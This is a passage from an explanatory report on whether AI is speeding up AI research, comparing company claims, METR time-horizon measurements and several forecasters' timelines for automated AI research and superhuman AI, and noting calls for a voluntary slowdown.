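Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so the same researchers would achieve 20% less this year than last without AI. If AI makes them 25% more productive, progress continues at the old rate (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). AI would then be a major factor in the year's gains, but the index would still rise in a straight line. The company may also release models more often while improving each one by less.

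They are harder to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include Gemini 4 Argon, which the company had explained differently a few weeks earlier. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, and because a company that sells AI has little to gain from understating what its AI can do. It does not necessarily contradict METR's result for Anthropic, since the two companies may use AI differently and measure progress with different indices.

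### Forecasts

Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier soon after METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published new forecasts on 10 November in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had also changed its date. The Forecasting Research Institute had polled its panels earlier, in April and May, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

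| Source | What it expects | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | By March 2028 (a goal) |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
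| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

The 23-year gap between the top and bottom of the table is partly because people were asked different questions. AI research happens on computers, and programs can score much of it. The institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those in which success is hard to measure, so a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it. Its panels also assumed that the milestone will arrive this century, and they answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

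Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will automate everything else once it has automated research. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the institute's. It therefore expects AI research to speed up so much that the remaining abilities follow quickly. The panels' medians allow for long delays.

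The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Previously, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report led many people to expect earlier dates. Forecasts that rely on the same partly redacted report do not confirm each other. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration will compound, which one year of faster progress can't establish.

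OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast, but it can still be compared with METR's trend. If that trend continues, the time horizon would reach a little over three working months by March 2028. An agent that completed half of all well-defined three-month projects would be extremely useful, but it might still need people to choose the projects and recognise the failures. Sankaralingam's date for the end of purely human research in computer architecture is April 2028, only a month later.

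Forecasts of this kind can change within weeks. At the start of 2026, Cotra expected the time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, which was close to her original forecast and made it more accurate than the revision, though the comparison is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime.

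The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Some people inside the AI companies want a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

A partial slowdown might not delay research much. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the processor time for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed processors for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.
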